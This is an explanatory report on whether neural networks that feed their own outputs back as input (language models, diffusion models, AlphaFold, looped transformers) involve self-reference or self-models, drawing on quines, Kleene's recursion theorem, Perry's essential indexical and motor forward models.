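# Self-reference and self-modelling in neural networks that revise their own outputs

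## How a network's output returns as its input

Many neural networks use output feedback, meaning that a network's earlier output or hidden state becomes part of its later input. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes the words it has already written as input when it generates the next one. A diffusion model starts from noise and refines its own rough estimate over many passes. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, sends a predicted structure through the same network again to improve it.

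People readily describe such systems as looking over their own work, which suggests something stronger than feedback. It may suggest self-reference, in which a symbol, sentence, program or representation stands for itself or for the system that contains it. Or it may suggest a self-model, an internal structure that carries information about the system's own states, dispositions or errors and that the system uses to predict, regulate or report them. Whether output feedback involves either is a question about function, and researchers can study it without deciding whether any network is conscious. They need to know exactly what the network receives back, since the answer could easily differ between a network that receives a word and one that receives two thousand numbers.

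### From weights to words

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the network. The numbers calculated along the way are called activations, and they differ with every input. Each layer of the network computes new activations from those of the layer before. So when a language model corrects itself in the middle of a conversation, its weights are the same as in the first attempt, and only the input and activations differ.

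Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model outputs the probability that each token in that vocabulary comes next. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token.

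In between, each layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update for layer k, leaving out some rescaling, as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₖ)

where h′ₖ is the stream after the attention step. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, and it compares that query with a key from every position up to and including its own. The better the match, the more of that position's value (another vector) it copies in. Nothing flows backwards, so an early token never learns what followed it.

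A piece of ordinary code called a sampler draws one token according to the network's output probabilities. *Tyler* (2026) writes the loop as xₜ₊₁ = [xₜ; emb(aₜ)], meaning that the next input is the old input with the vector for the chosen token aₜ appended. The network then runs again on the new input. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds.

The software stores the keys and values of all past positions in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute the whole text every round. *TokenGate* (2026) describes how reading the prompt fills this cache and generation appends to it. The user's words and the model's own are therefore stored together in the same format.

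Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache holds nothing beyond the residual stream, because fixed matrices compute every key and value from that stream. They also discarded the cache and recomputed it from scratch, and each of the six models they tested produced the same 30 tokens as before. The largest model had 4 billion weights, and the sampler always chose the most likely token. (In layers that attend only to a recent window, recomputing the keys also requires each token's position in the window.) At the bottom layer, the residual stream contains only the tokens. The same tokens in the same order therefore put the network in the same state, apart from rounding errors, whoever supplied them. So the cache is not a private memory that might let the network know things about its own writing that no reader of the text could know.

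### Written text

In ordinary generation, each token a model produces is added to its input before it produces the next. A whole draft also returns as input when someone asks the model to criticise and rewrite it. Chat software turns the entire history into one flat prompt, as *Curved Inference* (2025) notes, so the draft, the request and the rewrite sit in a single sequence, with special tokens marking each turn's speaker.

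Only the identity of each chosen token returns to the network, and it carries little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) puts the amount at about 15 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of some 33,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. That second figure measures storage rather than useful content, so the 2,700-fold gap probably overstates the loss. Still, the token omits which other tokens were considered and how close they came to being chosen.

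*Tyler* goes further and holds that a reasoning state must pass through a token before it can influence later steps. This seems too strong, because later positions can attend to keys and values from the middle layers of earlier positions, which carry much information that was never output as a token. But a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer of a later position only through a token.

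Someone other than the model can supply exactly the same input. On-policy text is text the model generated itself in the present context, while a prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage of reading the prompt.) If a prefill matches on-policy text token for token, the network cannot distinguish the two. Pasting the draft into a user message has nearly the same effect, though the turn markers differ.

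### A decoded estimate

Researchers train a diffusion model by damaging examples with noise or blanks and having the network estimate the originals. To generate a new example, the network starts from pure noise or all blanks and estimates repeatedly, each time from a slightly cleaner input. In the basic version, the program uses each estimate only to set the direction of the next small update, then discards it. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) points out that this is wasteful and adopts self-conditioning, a method from Chen and colleagues that gives the network its previous estimate as an extra input. For text, the network receives at each position an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the probabilities it gave those tokens one step earlier.

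An estimate fed back as a mixture of tokens preserves the network's uncertainty at each position, which a single written token does not. It does not preserve the activations that produced the estimate or the dependencies between positions. If the network gives weight to both "New York" and "Los Angeles", it gets back a mixture of "New" and "Los" followed by a mixture of "York" and "Angeles", with nothing to show which first word goes with which second word.

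*Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that training might shape the first estimate to help the second pass, even if that made the estimate less accurate. The paper's method prevents this by cutting off the training signal between the two passes, so that the returned estimate remains a guess about the data. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) describes the returned estimate as a fixed function of quantities the network already has access to. Its training procedure supplies the estimate for a quarter of the examples and zeros for the rest, so the network learns to work with or without it.

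AlphaFold's version is called recycling. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) feed the network's outputs back into the same modules and report a marked gain in accuracy with little extra training time. They traced two proteins through four passes. The right structure appeared early for one, while the other's predicted structure changed several times and needed nearly the whole depth of the network. Recycling can correct wrong structures as well as refine good ones. In *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy*, about half of the predictions that reached at least medium accuracy after three recycles had been incorrect before recycling.

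AlphaFold can refine a draft structure that it did not produce. Adiyaman, Edmunds and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of protein tertiary and quaternary structure predictions*, took 16 structures that the AlphaFold team had submitted to a prediction contest and 47 from the five next-best groups, and entered each into AlphaFold as a template, an input meant for known structures of related proteins. By average change in a standard score of local accuracy, AlphaFold improved 87.5% of its own team's structures and all of the others. With the usual alignment of related protein sequences switched off, the figures were 81.25% and 97.8%. The other groups' structures were worse to begin with and had more room to improve, so the higher percentages do not show that AlphaFold is better at refining drafts from other sources. The test also used the template input, whereas recycled outputs enter AlphaFold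 through a different one.

### A raw hidden state

Some networks skip decoding altogether. A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, carries a hidden state from one word to the next and updates it each time. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to its hidden state before answering. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic scheme as

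h₀ = P(x), then hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ) for R rounds, then ŷ = G(h_R)

Here P turns the input x into the first hidden state, F is a block repeated with the same weights every round, and G computes the prediction ŷ from the last state. Huginn, a model of this type, repeats a block of four layers and feeds the original input into it every round.

A hidden state can also become input at a later position in the sequence, which Le and colleagues do not count as looping. *Lapras* (2026), a language model for time series, passes the state from its last layer through a mapping and feeds the result in where the vector of a chosen token would normally go. Because no token is sampled, the state can represent several possible continuations.

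Passing the hidden state from one round to the next loses little or no information. But each round of a basic loop replaces the previous state, so earlier states are lost, and a recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Researchers can supply a hidden state from outside by writing its numbers directly into the network, but a chatbot user has no way to do this.

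### One wrong answer, followed through

Suppose someone asks a language model for 17 × 6, which is 102. After reading the question, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "112" and 0.4 to "102" (treating each number as one token, for simplicity), and the sampler draws "112". The user asks the model to check, and it works through the multiplication in steps and gets 102.

| Step | What the network has access to | What it does not have |
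|---|---|---|
| Draft: "112" | The question, and the activations it computed while reading it | Any answer of its own to inspect |
| Reread, after the request to check | The token "112", plus keys and values from every earlier position, including the one where 112 and 102 were competing | The final probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the sampler's random draw |
| Revision: 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, so 102 | All of the above, and each line of working as soon as it is on the page | Any means of deleting "112", which stays in the text |

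When the network rereads its output, nothing in the text marks "112" as wrong. The network might correct it by redoing the multiplication and finding a mismatch, just as it would when checking someone else's work. Or the later positions might pick up, through the cache, some trace of how close the network had come to writing "102". The correction would look the same on the page either way, but only the second process would draw on information about the network's own earlier state.

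If a developer had put "112" there as a prefill, the tokens would be the same, so the cache would be the same, and the network would give every possible revision the same probability as before. The revision can therefore draw at most on a record of how well the number fitted what the network was about to output, not on a record of who wrote it.

With self-conditioning, the near-tie would have returned as part of the input, a blend containing slightly more of "112" than "102". In a looped transformer, the state would have passed through the same layers again before either number was a candidate output.

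### Looking inside

To find out which process is at work, researchers have to look at the activations, and four general methods recur in the experiments.

Probing means training a small classifier on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer the network just wrote is wrong. If the classifier does well on cases it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property.

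Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs. If the network's behaviour changes as expected, activations along that vector have some influence on the behaviour.

Ablation means removing a component or a direction, often by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing what gets worse. A drop in performance is evidence that the network was using the removed part, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since another pathway may do the same job.

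Patching means copying activations from one run of the network into a run on a different input and letting that run continue. If its output moves towards that of the first run, the copied activations carry information the output depends on.

Probing takes the least effort of these methods and is the easiest to over-interpret. A probe shows that information is present, but Barez and colleagues warn that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a small image network they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes could decode the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations for image patches containing shapes, yet patching those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did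 poorly, but patching changed the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. It broke down a probe that separates true statements from false ones into finer features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones driving the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both their match and how active they were flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as features chosen for their match alone.

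Even if a probe could detect, from the activations just after "112", that the network had given similar weight to two answers, that alone would not show that the correction used this information. The network might have corrected the answer by redoing the calculation, and a full account of that process need mention only numbers, tokens and multiplication. This leaves open whether anything in the network represents the network itself when it revises its draft.

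## Self-reference: when something stands for itself

"This sentence has five words" is about itself, and it is true. "This sentence has seven words" is also about itself, but it is false, so a thing can refer to itself and be wrong about itself. The most famous example, "This sentence is false", is a paradox. Much self-reference is harmless, though, and it also occurs outside logic. Bartlett (1987) collects examples from linguistics, set theory, physics and psychotherapy in *Varieties of Self-Reference*, and declines to give a single definition for them all.

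In each of these sentences, the word "this" makes the sentence refer to itself, but only for someone who reads English. Perlis (1997), in *Consciousness as Self-Function*, calls such cases delegated self-reference. The sentence expresses nothing until a community of speakers connects "this" with the marks on the page.

### A program that prints its own source

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading the file that holds it. The obvious approach fails. A print command has to contain the text it prints, so that text would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a solution in two lines of the programming language Python:

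```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

Line 1 stores a text template for the whole program under the name s, with a gap marked %r. Line 2 fills the gap and prints the result. The % operator takes a template on its left and the value to insert on its right, and here both are s.

| Part of the template | What line 2 does with it | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | Copies it out | `s = ` |
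| `%r` | Replaces it with the whole template, in quotation marks | `'s = %r\nprint(s%%s)'` |
| `\n` | Starts a new line | (line break) |
| `print(s%%s)` | Copies it out, turning the double %% into a single % | `print(s%s)` |

The output matches the program character for character. The expression `s%s` uses the s on the left as instructions for what to print and the s on the right as data to copy into the gap. There is no regress because the template has a gap where it would otherwise need a copy of itself.

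The program contains a complete description of itself only because a programmer made the description match the program. If someone adds a comment as a third line, the program still prints only the original two lines, so it is no longer a quine. It has no code that could detect the mismatch.

### The recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that the same trick works for any computation at all. Every program can be written as a number, its code. Let {z}(x) be the result of running program number z on input x. Kleene's second recursion theorem, as Moschovakis states it in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*, holds that for every computable function f there is a number z such that

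{z}(x) = f(z, x) for every x

Kleene's recursion theorem implies that, for any computable task that takes a program's code plus some other input, some program performs that task on its own code without being given the code. Lecture notes from the University of South Carolina compare this to a machine that has its own description on its tape "for free". For example, the program is a quine if the task is to print the code, and it prints its own length if the task is to count the code's digits.

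The proof is short. Let d(y) be the code of a program that, given x, runs program y on the pair (y, x). Getting from y to d(y) is mechanical text editing, so some program p can compute f(d(y), x) from y and x. Now let z = d(p). Then

{z}(x) = {p}(p, x) = f(d(p), x) = f(z, x)

In {p}(p, x), p appears once as the program that runs and once as its input, just as s appeared twice in the quine.

On the web page *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates the idea with a drawing of a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror. The robot sees its whole program in the mirror and copies it onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot needn't contain a complete copy of itself. Case calls the result a complete low-level self-model, and says the robot does whatever its builders designed it to do with the model. This report uses a stricter definition,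 under which a copy that the robot never uses is not a self-model.

### A machine that builds itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself, when factory machines seemed able to make only simpler things. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set out the solution and connect it to Kleene's theorem. It has three parts:

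- a constructor A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts
- a copier B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it
- a controller C, which runs the other two in order

φ(X) is the description of machine X. The complete system is A + B + C together with φ(A + B + C). C first has B copy the description. C then has A build a new A + B + C by following one copy, attaches the other copy to the new machine, and releases it. The new machine can reproduce in the same way. As in the quine, the description serves as both instructions (for A) and data (for B). Zhang and colleagues derive the quine from the theorem with the task "print this code", and the automaton with the task "build the machine this code describes".

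Von Neumann also considered adding a part D that does something unrelated to reproduction. A random change to the description of D passes to all later generations, which is how he accounted for inherited mutations. More important here, if D breaks in the parent, the offspring still gets a working D, because the description records only how to build the machine and doesn't change with the machine's condition.

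### Networks that output their own weights

A network's counterpart to source code is its weights, so a network quine would have to output its own weights. It can't do this all at once, since a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs already has 10,000 of them. Chang and Lipson therefore numbered the weights and trained a small network to take one number at a time and output the weight at that position. They measured its failure as

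L = Σ (f(c) − θ_c)², summed over every position c

where θ_c is the actual weight and f(c) is the network's answer.

Chang and Lipson's network had 20,100 weights and one input for each. Connecting those inputs to a layer of 100 units takes about two million more numbers, each of which would need its own input if it counted as a weight. Chang and Lipson avoided this by setting the connections at random, keeping them fixed and not counting them as weights. Even a perfect result would therefore have reproduced only about 1% of the numbers that determine what the network does.

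Before training, L was 90.16. The best ordinary training method reduced it to 32.10. Regeneration, which replaced the weights with the network's own outputs between rounds of training, reduced it to 0.86, an average error of 0.0065 per weight. However, a network whose weights are all zero always outputs zero and so scores perfectly, and regeneration without training quickly moves towards that solution. With training in between, the weights looked normal in size on visual inspection, but some of the improvement may still have come from smaller weights rather than more accurate outputs.

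Chang and Lipson also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while reproducing itself. It got 90.41% of the digits right, against 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. As training went on, it became better at digits and much worse at reproducing itself.

Each output of Chang and Lipson's quine stands for one weight, under a numbering the experimenters chose. They could have used the same method to train the network to output another network's weights, probably more easily, because those weights wouldn't have changed during training. The outputs refer to this network because its makers set its own weights as the target, much as "this sentence" refers to a sentence because readers interpret it that way.

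### Networks that rewrite their own weights

A self-referential weight matrix needs no outside reader to close the loop. In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber gave every weight in a network an address, so that the network's outputs could select a weight, read it and write a new value, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) recount in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, designed a version that scales better because it changes many weights together. Leaving out some rescaling, and using one learning rate where the actual version has four, each step is

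(y, k, q, β) = W x

W ← W + β (W q − W k) ⊗ k

The matrix W multiplies the input x to produce the ordinary output y, along with a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. The matrix currently returns W k for the key and W q for the query. The update changes W so that its output for k moves closer to the old W q. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so two short vectors can specify a change to a whole matrix.

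The matrix W changes with every input, unlike a language model's weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) replaces attention in a transformer with such a matrix. Ordinary training sets only the matrix's starting values, which have to encode how to make all later changes.

Irie and colleagues report competitive performance on learning from a few labelled examples and on procedurally generated games. Kirsch and Schmidhuber dropped the outer training, starting from random weights and giving more running time to the self-modified versions that scored best. Given two slot machines, one of which always paid out, the network found the right one after about 40 rounds, no faster than a search that changed weights at random. It beat random search at balancing a pole on a cart, but kept the pole up for only about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that these tests are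 very small.

Two of Kirsch and Schmidhuber's results suggest that access to its own weights doesn't give a network a kind of self-knowledge that other networks lack. First, they proved that a network with fixed weights and a large enough memory can produce the same outputs as any self-referential one by keeping the changing "weights" in its memory, so rewriting weights adds nothing in principle to what a network can compute. Second, when they swapped the good and bad slot machines at random intervals, the self-referential network adapted only if its input included the rewards it had received, even though it could read and write its weights either way. The keys and queries pick out the network's own weights, much as an address picks out a place in a computer's memory, but they carry no information about whether those weights are any good.

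### The shopper with the torn sack

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Perry finally realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what changed when he realised this.

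Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He was that shopper, so he already had a true belief about himself. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Any other description has the same problem. If Perry thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi and learned that this philosopher was spilling sugar, he would still need to know that he was that philosopher.

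Perry also imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a messy shopper in one, fails to recognise himself and thinks, correctly, "He is making a mess." He then speeds up to catch the man.

Perry concludes that what someone believes is different from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but anyone in the state they would express as "I am making a mess" looks in their own cart. Some philosophers have since argued that words like "I" aren't essential in this way, but Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that they are. The two states lead to different actions, which is useful for studying networks because an observer can test for the difference without settling what a belief is.

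Until he stopped following the trail of sugar, Perry was output-reading, which means processing the content of one's own earlier output as one would process the same content from any source. The sugar was his own output, it affected where he walked, and he correctly took it as evidence of a torn sack. But he lacked self-attribution, which means representing an output as produced by oneself. A language model could find a mistake in its own draft with or without self-attribution.

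### Errors as one's own

Perlis, a computer scientist, asks what a machine would need to have Perry's "I". He imagines a robot called Ralph whose memory contains the sentence "Ralph is American", but nothing yet connects the name to the robot. Tying "I" to Ralph's body would let him order a replacement for a broken arm, but he could do the same for another robot, Sue, if he knew which factory built her. Adding "I am Ralph", or "'I' means the robot with this serial number", only adds more sentences to interpret. Perlis counts this as another weak form of self-reference.

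Now suppose Ralph needs the arm within 24 hours. He has to limit the time he spends choosing a supplier, but keeping track of that time also takes time, and so does keeping track of the tracking. Perlis argues that separate modules, each watching the one below, would never catch up. Ralph has to treat all of it as one system reasoning about itself, "including that very observation". Perlis calls this strong self-reference and offers three conditions. An agent strongly refers to itself through an action if

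1. it models its performance of the action
2. that modelling is part of the performance
3. the model includes the fact that it is part of the performance

Perlis admits that these are rough guides rather than a precise definition, and knew of nobody who had tried to build such a machine. The deadline argument also looks weaker than Perlis thinks. An alarm set for 23 hours would count the time Ralph spends on planning, tracking his planning and everything else without representing any of these activities.

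The argument from error is better. You see John's grey hair and believe that he is old, then learn that he is 25. On Perlis's account, correcting yourself involves seeing "John is old" as a belief you held, as distinct from a fact about John. A database could simply overwrite the entry, of course. The difference would show up in what else changed. Someone who recognises a mistake as their own may also stop judging people's ages by their hair. Likewise, a model that wrote 112 for 17 × 6 could replace the number with 102 and leave it there, or it could also go back over the other products it had calculated. Rechecking would not prove that it had attributed the mistake to itself, since a careful reader might do the same with a stranger's work, but the gap between those two cases is something an experiment can look for. (Perlis presents strong self-reference as a theory of consciousness. The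 functional requirement doesn't depend on that.)

### A program that simulates itself

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to build a program with rather more to do than a quine. They start with a function f_T that simulates a given program for at most T steps. The limit ensures that the simulation ends, since a program that simulated itself without one could go on simulating itself simulating itself for ever. The theorem then supplies a program e* whose behaviour is the same as simulating e* for up to T steps. In their notation,

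φ_e* ≃ φ_f_T(e*)

where φ_e is the function that program e computes and ≃ means that two programs give the same results. Textbooks already called this program "introspection".

They then add a step V, which scores the simulated run, and a step M, which edits the code to improve the score. By the same theorem, there is a program that simulates itself, scores the result and outputs a revised version of itself, which can then do the same, and so on. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems need this structure to keep improving themselves without outside help, much as von Neumann's machines needed a description of themselves to avoid making ever simpler offspring. They prove part of this by showing that an idealised, self-contained program can rewrite all of itself only if it contains a description of its whole body and something that can read that description. This doesn't guarantee that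 the revisions are improvements, and Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether they are.

To compare language models with this ideal, they turn it into four criteria and review published experiments against each.

| Criterion | What the system has to do | Their verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling | Build an internal model of its own computation | Partial |
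| Self-simulation | Run that model to predict its own behaviour | Weak |
| Self-evaluation | Compare the predictions with what happened | Unreliable |
| Self-modification | Change how it works to reduce the mismatch | Shallow |

They call the result "quasi-introspection", meaning scattered and approximate self-knowledge that resembles introspection in some respects. They give three reasons why current models fall short. First, a model has no known access to its own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in its input. Programs such as Gödel Agent, which rewrite their own code, change the software around the model, not the model itself. Second, a single pass through the network allows only limited step-by-step computation. Writing out its reasoning gives the model more steps, but these operate on words and don't simulate the weights. Third, when a model outputs "I am uncertain", it may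 be repeating a phrase common in its training text rather than reporting its state.

The last of these is a problem for every study of self-reports. The first is less troubling than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues ask for a description complete enough to support rewriting the entire system, and people would fail that test too, since nobody can list the connections between their own neurons. They also point out that the review does not test the theory. It finds no evidence of complete introspection, but a model might still have and use some partial information about itself.

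A complete self-description isn't worth much by itself. A quine contains every character of its source, but no information about how long it takes to run or whether its last output was correct. A system can refer to itself completely and still have almost no information about itself. Perry had no description of his own workings, but one fact about his present situation, that the torn sack was in his cart, was enough to make him stop.

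## Self-models: when a system uses information about itself

Perry stopped because he had learned something about himself and acted on it. A self-model lets a system do the same kind of thing. An internal structure counts as one if it meets three conditions:

1. Information: it carries information about the system's own states, dispositions or errors.
2. Tracking: it would change if they changed.
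3. Use: the system uses it to predict, regulate or report them.

A car that turns off its air conditioning when it is low on fuel could estimate the fuel from a float in the tank or from the distance driven since the last fill-up. Both normally carry information about the fuel. If the tank leaks, the float drops but the distance stays the same, so the distance fails on tracking. If the float's wire comes loose, a mechanic could still open the tank and read the level from the float, but the car can't respond to it, so the float fails on use. An outside thermometer might also control the air conditioning and track the temperature perfectly, but its information is about the weather, not the car.

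### Memorised descriptions and unread signals

People who study representation in general draw similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether anything uses it. On the loosest view they describe, heart rate represents excitement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two stricter criteria from Harding: a pattern of activations must carry information about some property, and the system must use that information in its task.

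Tracking needs separate attention in language models because they can learn sentences about themselves from their training text. For example, "I am a language model" is true and carries a little information, since most things that output it are language models. But the model would probably still output it if someone damaged its weights so that it could no longer multiply, or doubled its number of layers and retrained it on the same text. "I sometimes make mistakes in arithmetic" might even be useful, if outputting it led the model to check its sums, but the model could keep producing it after an upgrade had made its arithmetic perfect.

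An unused signal has the opposite problem. The activations after "112" might contain a sign of error that tracks the model's mistakes very well, but if it had no effect on any later layer, the model would not be using it. Some of the information that probes find has no such effect.

Tracking and use therefore require different experiments. Researchers test tracking by changing the system and checking whether the supposed self-model changes too. To test use, they alter the supposed self-model and observe the effect on the system.

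### Programs that inspect themselves

In computer science, reflection is a program's ability to reason about its own operation. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (Smith, 1982) shows how to build this ability into a programming language, and Smith's *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* gives a shorter account. Programs in Lisp, a language long popular in AI research, could already refer to themselves. Smith argues that they also needed an account of themselves and a systematic connection between that account and the running program. Without that connection, the account would be useless because the program could not apply it to itself.

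Events have to shape a system's description of itself, and that description has to affect what the system does next. Smith imagines capsizing a canoe in rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. He would need a record of what he was doing when the canoe tipped over, because a name for himself or a general description of himself wouldn't help. Whatever he concluded would then have to change how he paddled. Smith notes that self-reference in mathematics involves no causation, because mathematical systems don't run. Kleene's theorem can give a program its own code, but not information about how the current run is going.

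A program in Smith's language, 3-Lisp, can both inspect and change its own execution. While an ordinary program runs, the software running it records the value of each variable and what remains to be done. The program normally has no access to these records. A 3-Lisp program can obtain them as data in the middle of a calculation and use them to change what happens next. The inspecting code runs one level up, as part of the process that runs the program. That level has another above it, and so on without end, though Smith shows how a finite machine can implement all the levels.

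In *Computational reflection*, Maes defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself "in a causally connected way". She illustrates causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If something pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has the same two-way link between its own workings and its stored description of them.

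One of Maes's examples shows how small a self-model can be. A program searches a family tree by going from each node to its parent. If a user has accidentally made the tree circular, the search continues until the program runs out of the memory it uses for unfinished steps. Maes adds a handler that responds to this overflow by checking whether the tree is circular. If it is, the handler stops the search and prints a message. If the tree is just very large, the handler lets the search continue with more memory. The overflow signal meets all three conditions because it carries information about the program's own memory, changes with that memory, and affects what the program does, even though it carries no other information about the program.

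Maes accepts that no system can represent everything about itself, and that some core must stay fixed for the system to keep running. But she holds that a reflective system always represents the aspects it covers accurately. This is a stronger requirement than tracking, which allows for occasional errors, such as a fuel gauge sticking for a day. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) even lists the possibility of misrepresentation among its criteria for representation. Requiring perfect accuracy would exclude nearly every self-model that brains and neural networks could plausibly have, so a self-model should be allowed to be wrong or out of date, as long as it generally changes with what it represents.

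### A description that works in one direction

A language model's written self-description can influence the model when it is included in the model's input. It is less clear that the model's behaviour shapes the description. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models describe themselves and put each description in the prompts of other models. All the models then faced the same 110 choices, such as whether to use a memorable rounded figure or the exact, awkward one in a headline. If a description captured the preferences of the model that wrote it, a model reading it should have made choices more like that model's.

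Babu and colleagues scored similarity from 0 to 1. Two separate runs of the same model scored 0.979, and unrelated models scored about 0.89 before reading anything. Reading a model's self-description did not, on average, bring other models closer to it, whether the description was 100 words long or 2,000. A plain list of the model's answers raised the score to between 0.955 and 0.960, so the other models could follow text well enough.

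The result was different when the experimenters first gave the author model a written policy about what to prefer. The description it then wrote moved other models 0.185 closer to its choices, nearly as much as the policy itself did (0.198). So the description changed when the preferences changed. But the author model had the policy in its prompt and could have restated it without using any information about its own workings.

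When the models were given their own ordinary self-descriptions, the similarity between their new and earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918, a slightly larger shift than unrelated prose of about the same length caused. In Smith's terms, the description affected behaviour, but there is little sign that behaviour affected the description. Babu and colleagues caution that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove a description false. For example, "I value honesty" could be true of a model without helping it decide whether to round a number.

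### Predicting the results of one's own commands

Motor control offers a better-established kind of self-model. As *InFoRM* explains, theories of movement usually include an inverse model, which turns a goal into commands to the muscles, and a forward model, which predicts the sensations those commands will produce. The forward model receives a copy of each command, called an efference copy. In symbols,

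ŝ = F(x, u)

where x is the estimated state of the body, u is the copy of the command, and ŝ is the predicted sensation. When the actual sensation s arrives, the difference s − ŝ is the prediction error.

Brains need such predictions because their feedback is late. According to *Brief Temporal Perturbations in Somatosensory Reafference Disrupt Perceptual and Neural Attenuation*, the delay can exceed 100 milliseconds, and someone who corrected a fast movement using only old feedback would tend to overshoot one way and then the other. A forward model lets the brain correct the movement before the feedback arrives. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, describe an ordinary engineering controller, which has no such prediction. It measures the current state, subtracts it from the desired state, and acts to reduce the difference.

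The same predictions help an animal distinguish sensations it caused from those it didn't. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people repeatedly say "ah" while researchers record their brain activity. (A corollary discharge is a signal from the motor system to the sensory system; it need not be an exact copy of the motor command.) The response in auditory cortex is smaller when people hear themselves speak than when they listen to a recording of the same sounds. It is also larger when researchers distort people's voices as they speak than when they don't, so the brain seems to predict roughly what it will hear as well as that a sound is coming. In the cricket, a single neuron suppresses the hearing neurons while the animal chirps. Its signal carries information about the cricket's own action and protects the cricket's hearing, but this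 doesn't require the cricket to have any idea of itself.

Forward models also pass a direct test of tracking. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019) had people tap a sensor with the right index finger, which made a lever tap the left one. A touch we cause ourselves normally feels weaker than the same touch from outside. According to *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, the participants made 500 taps with either no added delay or a 100-millisecond delay, and the experimenters then tested both timings.

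| Delay during the 500 taps | Immediate touch afterwards | Touch delayed by 100 ms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Felt weaker | Did not feel weaker |
| 100 ms | Did not feel weaker | Felt weaker |

The prediction changed when the relation between command and sensation changed. Brain scans in *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch* fit this account. The usual reduction in activity in one touch-processing area of the cortex vanished after people had got used to the delay. The delay was in the apparatus, which a forward model can include because it covers everything between a command and its result, even outside the body.

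### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers normally specify a robot's shape and joints, but some robots learn these for themselves. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a robot on brief video of its own movements until it could predict where its body would be after a given motor command. The robot used the resulting simulation to plan movements, detect abnormalities and recover from damage.

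The three conditions are easy to see when a robot is damaged. The method in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) compares the model's prediction of the robot's shape with its shape in camera images. If the error is much larger than before, the body has probably changed. The program then searches for the joint angles that best match the images, which helps identify the kind of damage, and updates the model from a small amount of new data.

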